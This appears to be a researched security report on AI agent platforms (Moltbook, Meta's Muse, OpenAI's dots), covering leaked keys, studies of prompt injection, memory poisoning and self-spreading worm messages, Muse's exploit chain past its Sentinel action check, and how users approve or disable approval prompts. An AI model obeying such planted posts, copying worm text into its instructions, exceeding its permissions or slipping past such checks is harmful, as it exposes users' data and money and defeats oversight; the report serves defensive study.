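Agents also posted secrets publicly, so no break-in was needed to get them. In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) collected 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments from the site's first 12 days and searched them for personal information. They found API keys, passwords and seed phrases (lists of words that restore a cryptocurrency wallet). Nobody can cancel a seed phrase, so the owner has to move the money to a new wallet before a thief takes it. Some of these secrets may be fake, since language models can invent realistic-looking keys. Zerhoudi and colleagues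 also found leaked API keys and login tokens, and report that they stayed up because nothing on the site filtered them out.

### Hostile posts

An intruder with write access to the open database could have put instructions into a popular post that thousands of agents were about to read. This would have been the most dangerous use of that access, because many of those agents could run commands and open their owners' files. The database fix stopped intruders from altering other accounts' posts, but anyone could still register an account and post hostile text.

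In *When Agents Talk*, the security company 10a Labs (2026) used a language model to classify 228,684 posts from Moltbook's first 17 days, and labelled 18.28% of them harmful. Most of these were manipulative rhetoric (12.88% of all posts) or insults and harassment (3.7%), though 10a Labs admits that the manipulative rhetoric category may catch too much. Only 1.48% of all posts, or 3,378, were explicitly malicious. This figure is more reliable than the others because a security specialist reviewed those posts by hand.

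Some of the malicious posts were well suited to exploiting an agent that runs with all of its user's access. One offered free use of Claude Opus 4.5 to agents that sent their requests through an unfamiliar server, whose operator could then have read every prompt and altered every answer. Another advertised a one-line command for joining a "hospital"; the command would have downloaded and run a stranger's script. A third told agents to save a file in their own skills folder, where it would have stayed after they left the site.

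A few accounts can produce many of the harmful posts. On 31 January two accounts, probably controlled by one person, published 7,179 spam posts, including 4,999 within a single minute. Of these 7,179 posts, 1,884 contained fake system messages meant to make other agents upvote and follow. If the classifier flagged all 7,179, the two accounts produced about a sixth of the harmful posts in the sample.

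In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) measured something different but found a very similar percentage: 18.4% of 39,026 posts contained "action-inducing" language. A post counted if it contained any word from a list that includes "do", "use", "run" and "should", so a post recommending a notebook app would count. The figure shows that agents often give each other advice, but it is little evidence of how much of that advice is dangerous. Posts with such language drew more warnings from other accounts, which is mildly reassuring.

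*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) examined 137,485 posts from nine days. Of the attacks it identified, 31.9% relied on social engineering, meaning persuasion and false pretences, and only 3.7% on prompt injection. Hostile posts got six times as much engagement as normal ones, but engagement is a poor measure of how many agents a post fooled, because a reply can be a warning and votes can come from fake accounts.

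### Do agents obey what they read?

Evidence about whether agents obey the posts they read comes from copies of Moltbook that researchers built and controlled. On Moltbook itself, researchers can count posts, but they can't see whether an agent obeys one, because that happens on its owner's machine.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*, tested whether false information on a copy of Moltbook would affect an agent's later advice to its owner. The posts contained no commands. One type of post recommended a version of a software package with a known security hole and called it ready for use. The agent read the post during a heartbeat visit, which in OpenClaw ran in the same session as the owner's conversation with the agent. The researchers then asked the agent, as its owner would, for advice on the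 same subject.

The experiment used five OpenClaw agents with different personalities, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. When a moderator appeared to have written the post and every comment agreed with it, the agent with a bold personality gave the bad advice 61% of the time and the sceptical one 17%. The average across all five was about 47%. Giving the agents a web search tool barely helped, partly because they could choose not to use it.

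The false information could also outlast the session. Agents saved it to long-term memory only when the owner asked them to save something. They saved it 27% of the time after a casual request to jot down anything interesting, and 91% of the time after an explicit request to review the day and save useful findings. After the explicit request, they gave the bad advice in a new session 76% of the time, or 42% with web search. An owner who had never seen the post would have little reason to doubt the advice.

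These rates apply to one small model and to a version of OpenClaw from January. They come mostly from tests in which the agent read a single planted post, though the effect persisted when the agent read that post among others in an ordinary feed.

A more dramatic worry is a worm, a post that makes each agent pass it on to others. In *Mind Viruses*, a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried to create one. They had a language model write many versions of a self-spreading message, kept those that spread best, and repeated the process. In the main test, agents with an OpenClaw-like set-up met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost everything except their files. To keep spreading, a message therefore had to get the agent to copy it into a file, ideally SOUL.md, which the software loads into the agent's standing instructions at every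 start.

If an infected agent passes such a message on with probability *p* at each meeting, the number of infected agents grows when each one meets more than 1/*p* others. Agents with the message in SOUL.md infected the other agent in 55% of meetings, so two meetings each would be enough. The rate was only 17% for agents that stored it in another file, mostly because they did not mention it. The messages that spread included one that deleted files from the user's home folder and one that ran an install script from an unknown source.

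How easily an agent was infected depended heavily on its model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused completely and warned the other agent, while GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Adding a paragraph to the agent's instructions that warned about self-spreading ideas stopped nearly all infections, even after the researchers evolved new messages to get around it.

The same method failed on a local copy of Moltbook. Agents were more suspicious of posts than of direct messages, and the message got lost among unrelated posts. Papadopoulos and colleagues achieved moderate spread on one model, Gemini 3 Flash, by adding ordinary malware, a script that overwrote SOUL.md as soon as the agent ran it. They found several attempts at self-spreading messages on the real Moltbook, but no evidence that any had been very successful.

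In one case in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a tester tried to get an agent to publish a fake system broadcast on a simulated Moltbook. The agent decoded the disguised text, recognized the fake broadcast and refused to publish it.

A worm made only of text looks unlikely on a site like this, at least with the models and methods tested. But an attacker can steal API keys without a worm if one agent in a thousand runs the command in a post and its owner keeps the keys on the same computer.

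### How many of the agents were real?

The 1.5 million registered agents had about 17,000 human owners, an average of roughly 88 agents each. That average is probably not typical, because a few people with scripts could have created most of the accounts. Gal Nagli of Wiz told Nolan (*Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, 2026) that he could register a million agents in minutes. Wiz concluded that the site was largely "humans operating fleets of bots".

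Far fewer accounts were ever active. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted about 121,000 accounts that had posted by 9 March. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) put the number of active agents at about 185,000 in an October revision of *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*.

People could also post by hand while posing as agents. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reports that human users staged some of the most famous posts, including one in which an agent seemed to rally others to invent a secret language. This undermines much of the early commentary about what agents do when left alone. It is also a problem for Manik and Wang, who assumed that agents had written everything in their data, including the warnings.

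If the sceptical reading is right, the main consequence for security is that there were fewer possible victims. A script that posts spam has no private files to steal, and a person typing into the site can't fall for prompt injection. So the number of people whose data was at risk in early February was probably closer to 17,000 than to 1.5 million, and some of them may have given their agents very little access.

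Having people behind some of the accounts doesn't make Moltbook any safer for the real agents because, as 10a Labs argues, a malicious instruction is just as dangerous when a person posts it. Fake accounts can also make an attack more effective. In the experiment by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, approving comments misled agents more than a moderator's name did, and anyone who controls a few dozen accounts can write such comments.

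### Proving that an account belongs to an agent

When Wiz examined Moltbook, the site had no way to distinguish an agent from a person running a script. An API key shows only that the sender of a post holds the key. The owner's post on X shows that somebody claimed the account, but not that a language model writes its posts.

In early February, Moltbook added a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that other websites use to keep bots out, to keep people out. According to 10a Labs, a person can solve it by hand or give it to a language model, then post whatever they like through the site's programming interface.

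A harder puzzle probably wouldn't do much to keep human-directed posts out, because a person can have an agent solve it and then tell the agent what to post. The line between human and agent posts is blurry anyway, since owners write the files that set their agents' personalities, beliefs and posting rules. 1F916, a forum for agents that Rheingold (2026) shared in August, doesn't try to enforce the distinction. It identifies each member by a cryptographic key, with no login or account, and its front page has a note telling human visitors that nothing stops them from posting by hand.

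Knowing which person is responsible for an account would be more useful. A site that reliably tied each agent to an owner could limit how many agents one person registers and ban spammers along with all their accounts. This would not stop a careful attacker with a single account, and another database leak would expose more sensitive records.

### Who owns Moltbook now

Meta announced on 10 March 2026 that it was buying Moltbook, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). It did not disclose the price. Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr, were to join Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI research division, on 16 March, according to a Reuters story in the Cyprus Mail (2026). A Meta spokesperson quoted in Ars Technica's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the AI agent social network* (2026) singled out the founders' "always-on directory" for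 connecting agents. The founders had built the network partly to let agents verify their identities, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta acquires AI agent network Moltbook* (2026), but identity verification was the part that had worked least well.

The site seems to have stayed busy after the sale. Zerhoudi and colleagues had collected 1.3 million posts by 9 March, and the October version of the study by De Marzo, Marin and Garcia covers more than 4 million.

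By then Moltbook had closed the database and added rate limits, content filters and restrictions on new agents. These changes make it harder to flood the site or take over accounts, but agents with access to private files still regularly download instructions from a server and read posts by strangers. An owner can make this much safer by running a separate agent for Moltbook, with no access to mail, files or keys.

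Imitators appeared within weeks. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues list several, including agent versions of X, 4chan, Stack Overflow, Craigslist and Tinder, and by February one directory linked to more than 50 sites for agents. Some of these sites let agents trade or find paid work, so an agent that acts on a false post there could lose its owner's money.

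## Meta's Muse: a design that keeps credentials away from the agent

Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026, with a free version and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes a chat that looks like a text thread, with an agent that keeps working when the user is away. People connect Muse to their mail, calendar and other accounts, as OpenClaw's users do, but they don't have to set up a server. *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) cites an estimate of 2.5 million downloads in the first 13 days.

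Meta described Muse's security design on launch day. Sheasha (2026), in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, writes that Meta had used the agent internally since early 2026 and that letting it run unattended "didn't always work out as planned". Meta assumed that the model would sometimes make mistakes and that attackers would sometimes mislead it through what it reads, so the company tried to limit the damage a misled agent can do.

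### Two compartments on one machine

Each user gets a separate virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, in Meta's cloud. One physical server can run many virtual machines, each with its own operating system and kernel, the core program that controls files, memory and network connections. Muse's phone apps and website connect directly to the user's machine, which stores the user's data and the credentials for every connected account.

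Meta divides this machine in two. The agent's own software runs in a container, together with the user's working files and any programs the agent starts. The credential store and the safety services run outside the container. Sheasha calls this "two isolated security domains on one box". A container is a weaker barrier than a virtual machine because the programs inside it have their own files and network connection but use the same kernel as everything else on the machine.

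Several restrictions make the container harder to escape. A program with full administrator rights inside the container has only an ordinary user's rights outside it. The program can't reconfigure the machine's network. The kernel also blocks some of its requests, including any that use io_uring, a part of Linux with a long history of security flaws.

The agent's software sends text out of the machine to the language model and gets text back. A service outside the container runs classifiers on this text in both directions, partly to spot prompt injection. Meta also trained the model to recognise such attacks.

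The agent's other contact with the outside world goes through Sentinel, a separate program that checks outgoing actions. According to SiliconANGLE, Sentinel looks for an existing policy that authorises each action and asks the user for approval if it finds none. It can also block an action outright.

The agent never receives the real credentials. A mail service still requires an access token, so Sentinel adds the real one to the request after it leaves the container. OpenClaw, by contrast, kept its API keys and chat tokens in readable files. A malicious email might still cause Muse's model to search for a mailbox token, but there shouldn't be one in the container.

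Payments work on a similar principle. According to Vellum, an AI software company, Muse pays with one-time virtual cards through Stripe Link. A thief who copied a card number after the purchase couldn't spend anything with it.

### How Muse sends an email

Suppose a user has connected a Gmail account and texts Muse, "Tell my landlord I'll be home on Thursday."

1. The phone app passes the message to the user's virtual machine.
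2. In the container, the agent's software combines the message with its instructions and notes and sends the text to the model. The safety service checks the text on the way.
3. The model writes a request to send an email, and the safety service checks that too.
4. The agent's software runs its mail tool, which prepares a request to Gmail without the real token.
5. Sentinel looks for a policy that covers the request. If the user has already allowed Muse to send mail, the request can go ahead. Otherwise Sentinel blocks it or asks the user.
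6. Sentinel adds the real token and passes the request to Gmail, which checks the token's scope as it would for any other app.
7. Gmail's answer goes back into the container, and the model tells the user that the message has gone.

Suppose a stranger emails the agent and asks it to forward a password-reset message, as in the attack described earlier. The classifiers may catch this. If they don't, the model writes a forwarding request and the outcome depends on step 5. A user who approves each message separately would see an unfamiliar address, but one who has given Muse standing permission to send mail might see nothing, because the request fits the policy.

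Keeping the token outside the container doesn't stop this attack, because the attacker needs to use the token only once and doesn't need a copy of it. It does stop the attacker from copying the token and using it later from another computer.

The protection therefore depends heavily on the policies. Axios reports that users can grant read and write access separately and limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. Meta doesn't require new approval for lower-risk actions that the user has already authorised, because people who see too many approval prompts start accepting them by reflex. Muse can also write its own connectors for services that Meta hasn't covered, so some of the requests Sentinel checks come from code that nobody at Meta has reviewed.

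Meta pays outside researchers to find ways past these barriers. The highest reward is $300,000, for an escape from the virtual machine into Meta's own systems. A successful prompt injection that affects a single user can earn up to $130,000, whereas OpenClaw's maintainers would close many reports of such attacks.

### What the container holds

James (2026), a developer, describes in *I asked Meta’s Muse for its filesystem* telling Muse in September to archive every file it could see in the container and send the archive to James's own Google Drive. Muse sent 6.8 gigabytes of files, including Meta's internal manuals, about 68 folders of skills, the agent's memory and the records of 113 subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts). The configuration files named services that Muse did not yet support, such as Slack and Dropbox.

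The archive also contained SSH keys, which are files that let a program log in to another computer. James could not determine whether the keys were active or what they gave access to, and reported them to Meta's bounty programme.

James did not escape from the container. James lists no tokens for a mailbox or any other connected account among its contents, which fits Meta's description of the design. The SSH keys are harder to reconcile with that description, because if they worked, the container did hold some credentials.

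The export also shows that Muse stores its memory in plain text files with names such as SOUL.md and MEMORY.md, much as OpenClaw does. The design does not try to keep these files away from the agent, which needs them to do its job. They may contain anything the user has told the agent about their health, money or family. For many people, a leak of this information would be worse than a leaked token, which the user can cancel.

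Sentinel was probably right to allow the upload, since James had connected the Drive account and asked for the files. But a program that compares actions with policies might not distinguish this upload from one prompted by a hostile web page. The attacker would still need to get the archive out of the user's Drive, for instance by having the agent share it.

### Malware on the user's Mac

On 21 September the security researcher Patrick Wardle disclosed a flaw in Muse's Mac app. An attacker needed malware already running under the user's account, but the malware needed no special macOS permissions. An undocumented setting controlled where the app sent speech for transcription. The malware could change this setting and capture the token the app used to control the agent.

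Columbus reports that Wardle used a hijacked session to locate a linked iPhone in Barcelona and start a Bluetooth scan on it. Malware on a Mac could therefore reach a phone it had not infected.

In this case, the app on the user's computer failed, not the container or Sentinel. Wardle's demonstration did not open the credential store in the cloud, but an attacker who can give the agent orders as its user hardly needs the credentials, because the agent can read the mail for them. Sentinel has no obvious way to detect that the orders come from someone else. Approval prompts might still stop some actions, unless the stolen session also lets the attacker answer them.

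Malware can do serious harm on a Mac without Muse, but a single token that controls an agent with access to many accounts is more valuable to steal and saves the attacker some work.

Meta fixed the app within a day by removing the setting from the released version. Columbus also found that company security teams had no central view of what employees' Muse agents could access, so after a theft like this they would struggle to work out which accounts to check.

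### Shared chats

Muse let users share a chat through a link. *One DNS Query Revealed 6,800 Meta Muse Chat Links* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that researchers found more than 6,800 of these links without breaking into Muse, and that some led to sensitive conversations.

They found the links in passive DNS records. DNS translates a hostname, such as example.com, into a server's numerical address. Passive DNS records are collections of these lookups, which some companies gather and let customers search. An encrypted connection hides the part of a web address after the hostname, so most services put the secret part of a sharing link there. Muse instead put revealing information in the hostname, and KIberblick's *Meta Muse* (2026) reports that the hostnames showed what the chats contained.

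An attacker needed only access to a passive DNS database. The leak involved chats that users had chosen to share, not their other conversations or connected accounts. But most people who send a link to a friend don't expect strangers to find it. The figure of 6,800 is probably an undercount, because no passive DNS database records every lookup.

Meta responded by suspending sharing. This prevents new links, but Meta can't delete the old hostnames from other companies' records. Sentinel did not protect against this leak, because the users themselves had asked Muse to publish the chats.

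### From a web page to the credential store

In late September, Reuters, citing The Information, reported that an outside researcher had found a flaw that could have let an attacker into a user's cloud virtual machine (carried in Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found*, 2026). The researcher reported the flaw through the bounty programme, and Meta strengthened Muse's safety warning.

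The damage from such a flaw depends on which part of the machine the attacker reaches. An attacker inside the container could read the agent's files and memory, while one elsewhere on the machine could also reach the credentials. Both are less serious for Meta than an escape into its own production systems, for which it offers its highest bounty, though the difference may matter little to the user whose machine is compromised.

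The security firm NebuSec demonstrated a complete attack on 20 November. The attacker needed the agent to open a malicious web page, and did not need malware on the user's devices or any of the user's passwords. KIberblick describes three flaws that NebuSec combined:

- **The browser.** Muse uses a built-in copy of Chromium for jobs such as turning web pages into PDFs. A flaw in it let the malicious page run code inside the container.
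- **Sentinel.** The outbound check misclassified certain requests, so the attacker's code could send the user's conversations and stored memories to an outside server without an approval prompt.
- **The Linux kernel.** Another flaw let the code leave the container and take full control of the virtual machine, including the credential store, the saved files and Sentinel itself.

The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026) reports that the researchers remained confined to the virtual machine and did not reach the shared server underneath or any other user's machine.

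NebuSec carried out the attack in a laboratory and says that Meta fixed every flaw before publication. Meta has not confirmed the fixes or commented publicly. KIberblick, citing NebuSec, reports that no real users were affected, but The Hacker News notes that NebuSec's write-up does not establish whether anyone accessed user data before the fixes.

The malicious page attacked the browser directly and did not need the language model to obey hostile text. Once the page was open, even a model that recognised every prompt injection would not have stopped the code. The safety service would not have helped much either, because it inspects the text going to and from the model.

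A tighter sandbox around the browser might have helped. James found that Muse runs its video-processing tools in their own sandbox, without network access, and that the jobs fail if the sandbox is missing. Meta can't cut a browser off from the network entirely, because it has to download pages, but it could limit what a PDF job can read and where it can connect.

NebuSec's code could also change the agent's memories. If an attacker alters a memory file, the agent will keep reading the altered version in later sessions, even after the browser is fixed. Anyone cleaning up after a real attack would have to check the memory as well as replace the credentials.

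### Did each control work as designed?

According to The Hacker News, NebuSec said the attack succeeded even though each of Muse's controls worked as designed. This is a fair description of only some parts of the system.

Meta had put the credential store outside the container, so code that had only got through the browser could not read it. The attacker needed a second serious flaw, in the kernel, to get any further. An agent that kept its tokens in ordinary files would have exposed them as soon as the attacker got through the browser.

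It is much harder to accept for Sentinel. Meta built Sentinel to control everything the agent sends out, yet it let private conversations go to a stranger's server without asking the user. Perhaps Sentinel followed its rules exactly and the rules miscategorized those requests, but that would still be a fault in Sentinel, and the user would have lost the same data.

The container is somewhere in between. Meta may have configured it as intended, but a container relies on the kernel to enforce its limits, and the kernel had a flaw. Meta limited the requests programs could make to the kernel, which removed some ways to attack it but not all. Sheasha had written that the agent "can't override" Sentinel, but after the kernel flaw gave the attacker control of the machine, code that had started inside the agent's container could override it.

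NebuSec would have been more accurate to say that Meta built the system it had described, and that the researchers found a flaw in each part they needed to get through. KIberblick adds that no layer made up for the failure of the one before it.

Meta patched the bugs, but part of the problem is the design. Researchers regularly find new flaws in Chromium and the Linux kernel, which are enormous programs, and Muse's browser opens pages that strangers control. An attacker who finds another pair of flaws could take the same route to the credentials.

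### Moving the check or the credentials to another machine

KIberblick suggests that an outbound check would be harder to bypass if it ran outside the agent's machine. The same reasoning applies to the credential store, and Meta could move either or both off that machine. The table compares what an attacker could do after taking full control of the agent's machine.

| Where Meta puts them | Stored credentials | Outgoing requests |
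|---|---|---|
| Both on the agent's machine, as in the system NebuSec attacked | The attacker can copy them and use them elsewhere until the user or the service cancels them | The attacker can send anything anywhere |
| Only the credential store elsewhere | The attacker can't copy them from the store, but may be able to have requests made with them | The attacker can send out any data already on the machine |
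| Only Sentinel elsewhere | The attacker can read them, but has to get them past Sentinel | Sentinel still applies its policies |
| Both elsewhere | The attacker can't copy them, and can use them only as the policies allow | Sentinel still applies its policies |

The last arrangement is clearly the safest of the four. An attacker who controlled the agent's machine would have roughly the same power as someone who had misled the model. They could misuse the user's standing permissions but could not turn off the check or steal the tokens. Meta could also cut off the compromised machine without replacing every credential.

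Using a second machine only works if it is separate from the agent's machine. Muse's apps connect directly to the agent's machine, so if approval prompts travelled the same way, an attacker on that machine could answer them without the user seeing them. Sentinel would therefore need its own connection to the user's phone. The second machine would also have to reject any policy change that came from the agent's machine.

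Even this arrangement would not have prevented the theft of conversations in NebuSec's demonstration. The theft needed only the browser flaw and Sentinel's misclassification, and Sentinel would presumably have made the same mistake on another computer.

Moving these parts also creates a privacy risk, because Sentinel has to handle a request in readable form to add a token to it. If Meta ran one shared Sentinel, a single system would handle the outgoing traffic of millions of people, and a shared credential store would be a very attractive target. A second, smaller virtual machine for each user would avoid both problems, but Meta would have to run twice as many machines for a product that many people use for free.

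An easier precaution is to make the stored credentials less useful. KIberblick recommends giving them short lifetimes and narrow permissions, and connecting only the accounts that the agent needs.

### The barrier around each user's machine

An attacker who broke out of a virtual machine could threaten other users and Meta. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Meta's engineers found several such weaknesses in the weeks before the launch. At least one would have let an ordinary Muse user reach sensitive internal Meta databases, according to a source inside the company and internal documents. Some of the flaws were in the Linux software that runs the virtual machines, and at least one was related to a flaw made public in July.

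The problem reached Mark Zuckerberg, and security teams worked nights and weekends on it. Koebler's source, who spoke to 404 Media anonymously, said that Meta rushed out "half-baked protections" to avoid delaying the launch and that many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable.

An internal Meta post supports part of this account, so that part does not rest on one person's word alone. In the post, written on 18 September, three Meta executives said that "a sudden spike" in reported escapes had led to a push to strengthen the service. The teams reduced what Muse agents could reach and limited the network destinations open to the agents and to the servers that run them. An attacker who escaped would have found fewer systems to connect to.

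The push began on 27 August and lasted what the post called a "handful of weeks and weekends". Meta launched Muse less than two weeks after the push began, so the first users probably arrived before the work was finished. But the post doesn't establish that the fixes were poor. Koebler notes that such a rush is not necessarily unusual before a major launch, and Meta's own engineers found these flaws before the public could use Muse.

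A Meta spokesperson told 404 Media that the company was proud of its work to make Muse "safe, secure and private". NebuSec's attack stopped at this barrier in November, which is mildly encouraging, though the attack may not have tested it seriously.

### What Meta can see, and Confidential VM

None of these barriers keeps Meta out. Company policy forbids staff from looking inside a user's machine, but David Singleton, a vice president of engineering at Meta Superintelligence Labs, acknowledged that Meta could technically do so, according to SiliconANGLE. The user has to trust Meta to follow its policy and to keep intruders out.

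Sheasha says that in normal use, Muse sends limited data off the machine to run the model and to collect telemetry (technical records of how the service is working). By default, Meta may also use what people ask its models. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that users can opt out of having their interactions used to train Meta's models, and that Muse doesn't share conversations or the contents of a user's machine with Meta's advertising systems. Users can disconnect a service at any time or tell Muse to forget something it has learned.

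Meta has promised a stronger version called Muse Confidential VM, which would encrypt the whole virtual machine with a key that only the user holds. Meta plans to run it in a trusted execution environment, hardware that protects a program's memory even from the server's operator. Meta is developing this version with Moxie Marlinspike, who created the encrypted messaging app Signal.

At launch, Meta said Confidential VM would arrive later in 2026. There was no sign of a release by early December, so Muse's users still depend on Meta's policy.

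If it works as Meta describes, Confidential VM should stop Meta's staff from reading a user's files. It could also protect those files if another user of the same server breaks out of their own virtual machine, since the intruder would find only encrypted memory. The model needs similar protection, because encrypting the user's virtual machine doesn't protect text sent elsewhere for processing.

Confidential VM would not have stopped the other attacks. Wardle's malware took control of the agent through the user's own Mac, and the shared chats had already left the machine. NebuSec's code ran inside the virtual machine, where the agent must be able to read the user's data, so the attacker could read it too.

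## OpenAI's dots: saved passwords and approval before action

OpenAI launched dots, its personal agents, on 29 September 2026, three weeks after Meta launched Muse. At first, personal accounts needed a ChatGPT Pro subscription, which starts at $100 a month, to use dots. On 2 December OpenAI opened dots to the $20 Plus plan and let the agents sign in to websites with passwords the user has saved.

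Dots use a lot of computing power. To reduce this, OpenAI now sends different tasks to different models, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. This could affect security, because a dot may be easier to mislead on some tasks than on others.

### What a dot can reach

Each dot has its own computer and browser in OpenAI's cloud and keeps working when the user's devices are off. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes an example in which a dot notices a price cut on a TV the user bought a few weeks earlier. The dot checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

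Users choose which apps to connect. More than 10,000 plugins are available, including Gmail, Google Drive, Slack and Instacart, according to Сизов (2026) in *OpenAI розгортає агента Dots для ChatGPT Plus*. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that Dots will soon have their own email addresses. A user could then forward a few relevant messages instead of connecting a whole mailbox, which would be safer. But unless OpenAI restricts who can write to the address, it will also let strangers send text directly to the agent.

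OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes how users give a dot goals and define what it can do on its own. Users can also set their preferences with Custom Rules. OpenAI runs a separate check before a dot acts, as Sentinel does for Muse.

An activity view lists what the dot is doing and has done. The user can open a task to see each step, or stop a task that is still running. This helps the user catch a slow mistake, but it is less useful against data theft, which may be over in seconds.

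Users have less control over a dot's memory. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's help pages, a dot and ChatGPT share memories, and users can't currently view, edit or delete individual dot memories. Turning off ChatGPT's memory setting stops the sharing, but the dot keeps the memories it already has. OpenClaw's owners, by contrast, can edit their agent's memory files.

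On personal plans, OpenAI may also train its models on what a dot does and on data from connected apps, unless the user turns off "Improve the model for everyone" in the data settings.

### Signing in with a saved password

Suppose a user keeps their passwords in 1Password, a password manager, and asks a dot to compare plans on their electricity account.

1. The dot asks for permission to open the electricity company's website, because by default it asks before visiting any new site.
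2. It reaches the sign-in page and asks the user to sign in.
3. The user picks the saved login in 1Password, checks the website address there and approves.
4. The password goes into the cloud browser, and the model doesn't see it.
5. If the company also wants a security code, the user supplies it.
6. The company's website accepts the login and stores a session cookie in the cloud browser. The dot goes on with the task.
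7. The cookie stays there afterwards, so the dot can return to the account without asking again until the session expires.

Users can also type a password into a form that ChatGPT provides. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explains that a second model helps protect this form by checking the request and the password's destination for signs of phishing. OpenAI wrote this before dots could use saved passwords, but the same check would make sense for saved passwords too.

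OpenAI says the model doesn't see passwords supplied through 1Password or typed into the form, but this assurance doesn't cover passwords that the user pastes into the chat or leaves in a document. Dots can also use the password manager on an iPhone or Android phone, or ChatGPT's own Password Manager. Xcelcor found no help page for ChatGPT's manager, so it could not tell readers how to remove a login saved there.

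Hiding the password from the model is worthwhile because a hostile web page can't get a dot to reveal a password the model never received. Many people use the same password on several sites, so a leaked password could expose their other accounts too.

1Password does not protect the session that follows a sign-in. Notebookcheck points out that the session cookie also bypasses the second factor. The website decides how long the session lasts, which could be minutes at a bank or months at a shop. Disconnecting 1Password stops new sign-ins but leaves the cookies from old ones in the cloud browser. To sign the dot out of a site, the user has to clear that site's cookies in the cloud browser settings.

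### What the user has not approved

In this example, the user gave the dot approval to visit the electricity company's site and sign in to compare plans. But unlike an OAuth token, a session cookie has no scope, so the website will generally let the dot do whatever the user could do after signing in.

OpenAI has to set any narrower limit. It says that permission to visit a website is separate from approval for important actions, and that ChatGPT should ask before it does anything hard to reverse or makes a financial or legal commitment. Bookings and payments are the obvious cases. For the most sensitive actions, such as changing a password or transferring money, the user has to take over.

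These rules mostly concern actions that change something, but a thief may only need the dot to read. Suppose that three days later the dot is looking for a plumber and opens a web page with hidden instructions to look up the user's address and recent bills in the electricity account and enter them in the page's enquiry form. The dot is still signed in to that account, and the user has already let it open the plumber's page. If neither the model nor the separate check detects the trick, the user may never see an approval prompt.

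The rule about changing passwords has a similar gap. In the password-reset attack described earlier, the agent only forwards an email and never changes a password itself, so OpenAI would have to block the forwarding.

OpenAI advises people to use a connected app instead of the browser when one can do the job. This is good for security as well as convenience, because many connected apps use OAuth, and the service itself then enforces the token's scope.

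### How carefully people read approval prompts

Approval prompts work only if people read them. The best data on this come from coding agents, whose permission prompts are frequent enough for their makers to measure how users respond.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* cites an earlier Anthropic figure of about 93%. Neither figure is strong evidence by itself that users approve carelessly, because nearly all the requests are probably harmless and a careful reader would approve nearly all of them too.

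A better test is to plant a dangerous request and see who notices. Anthropic slipped a dangerous command in among the routine prompts of paid testers' coding sessions. Hyrax reports that the testers caught it in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%). Their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier caught 937 of the same commands (89%) and did not get worse as the session went on.

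The decline suggests that habit is part of the problem, but even the fresh testers missed five out of six dangerous commands. Some may not have understood what the command would do, and paid testers have less to lose than people whose own files are at stake. Users of a dot might do better with a prompt like "Send $400 to this account?", which is much easier to understand than a line of code.

The way a product words its questions could also matter. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of individual prompts. Hyrax infers that they read plans carefully and click through prompts by reflex. That may be right, but people also reject plans because they want something done differently, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangers they notice.

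Frequent approval prompts also lead people to switch them off. The Decoder reports that in an Anthropic usage study, new users automatically approved all of Claude Code's actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users gave it more freedom. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes the same pattern with Codex at OpenAI, where employees allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run nearly any program it writes. One employee had permanently approved a command that starts a second copy of Codex with its restrictions turned off.

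### Asking always, asking sometimes, or asking another model

A product that asks the user to approve every action can take a harmful one only if the user approves it. In Anthropic's test, people approved 86% of the dangerous commands.

Dots ask for approval only before some actions, which users may find less bothersome. But the software may class a harmful action as routine and take it without asking. Sentinel made this kind of mistake in NebuSec's attack on Muse, when private conversations left the machine without an approval prompt.

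A third design, which Trębacz and colleagues describe in Codex, gives the decision to another model. Most actions stay inside a sandbox and need no approval. For an action outside the sandbox, a separate agent considers the user's request, the security policy and the likely effects, then approves or refuses the action. It gives a reason for any refusal so that the first agent can look for a safer way to do the job.

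In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer alternative four times and stopped to ask the user three times. With manual approval, the user would have seen all 720 requests.

The reviewer also makes mistakes. In artificial test cases, it refused 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection and 90.3% of those where the agent overstepped on its own, for example by deleting something it shouldn't have. OpenAI's testers misled it into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this kind of system ever to offer firm guarantees. The reviewer never examines what the agent does inside the sandbox.

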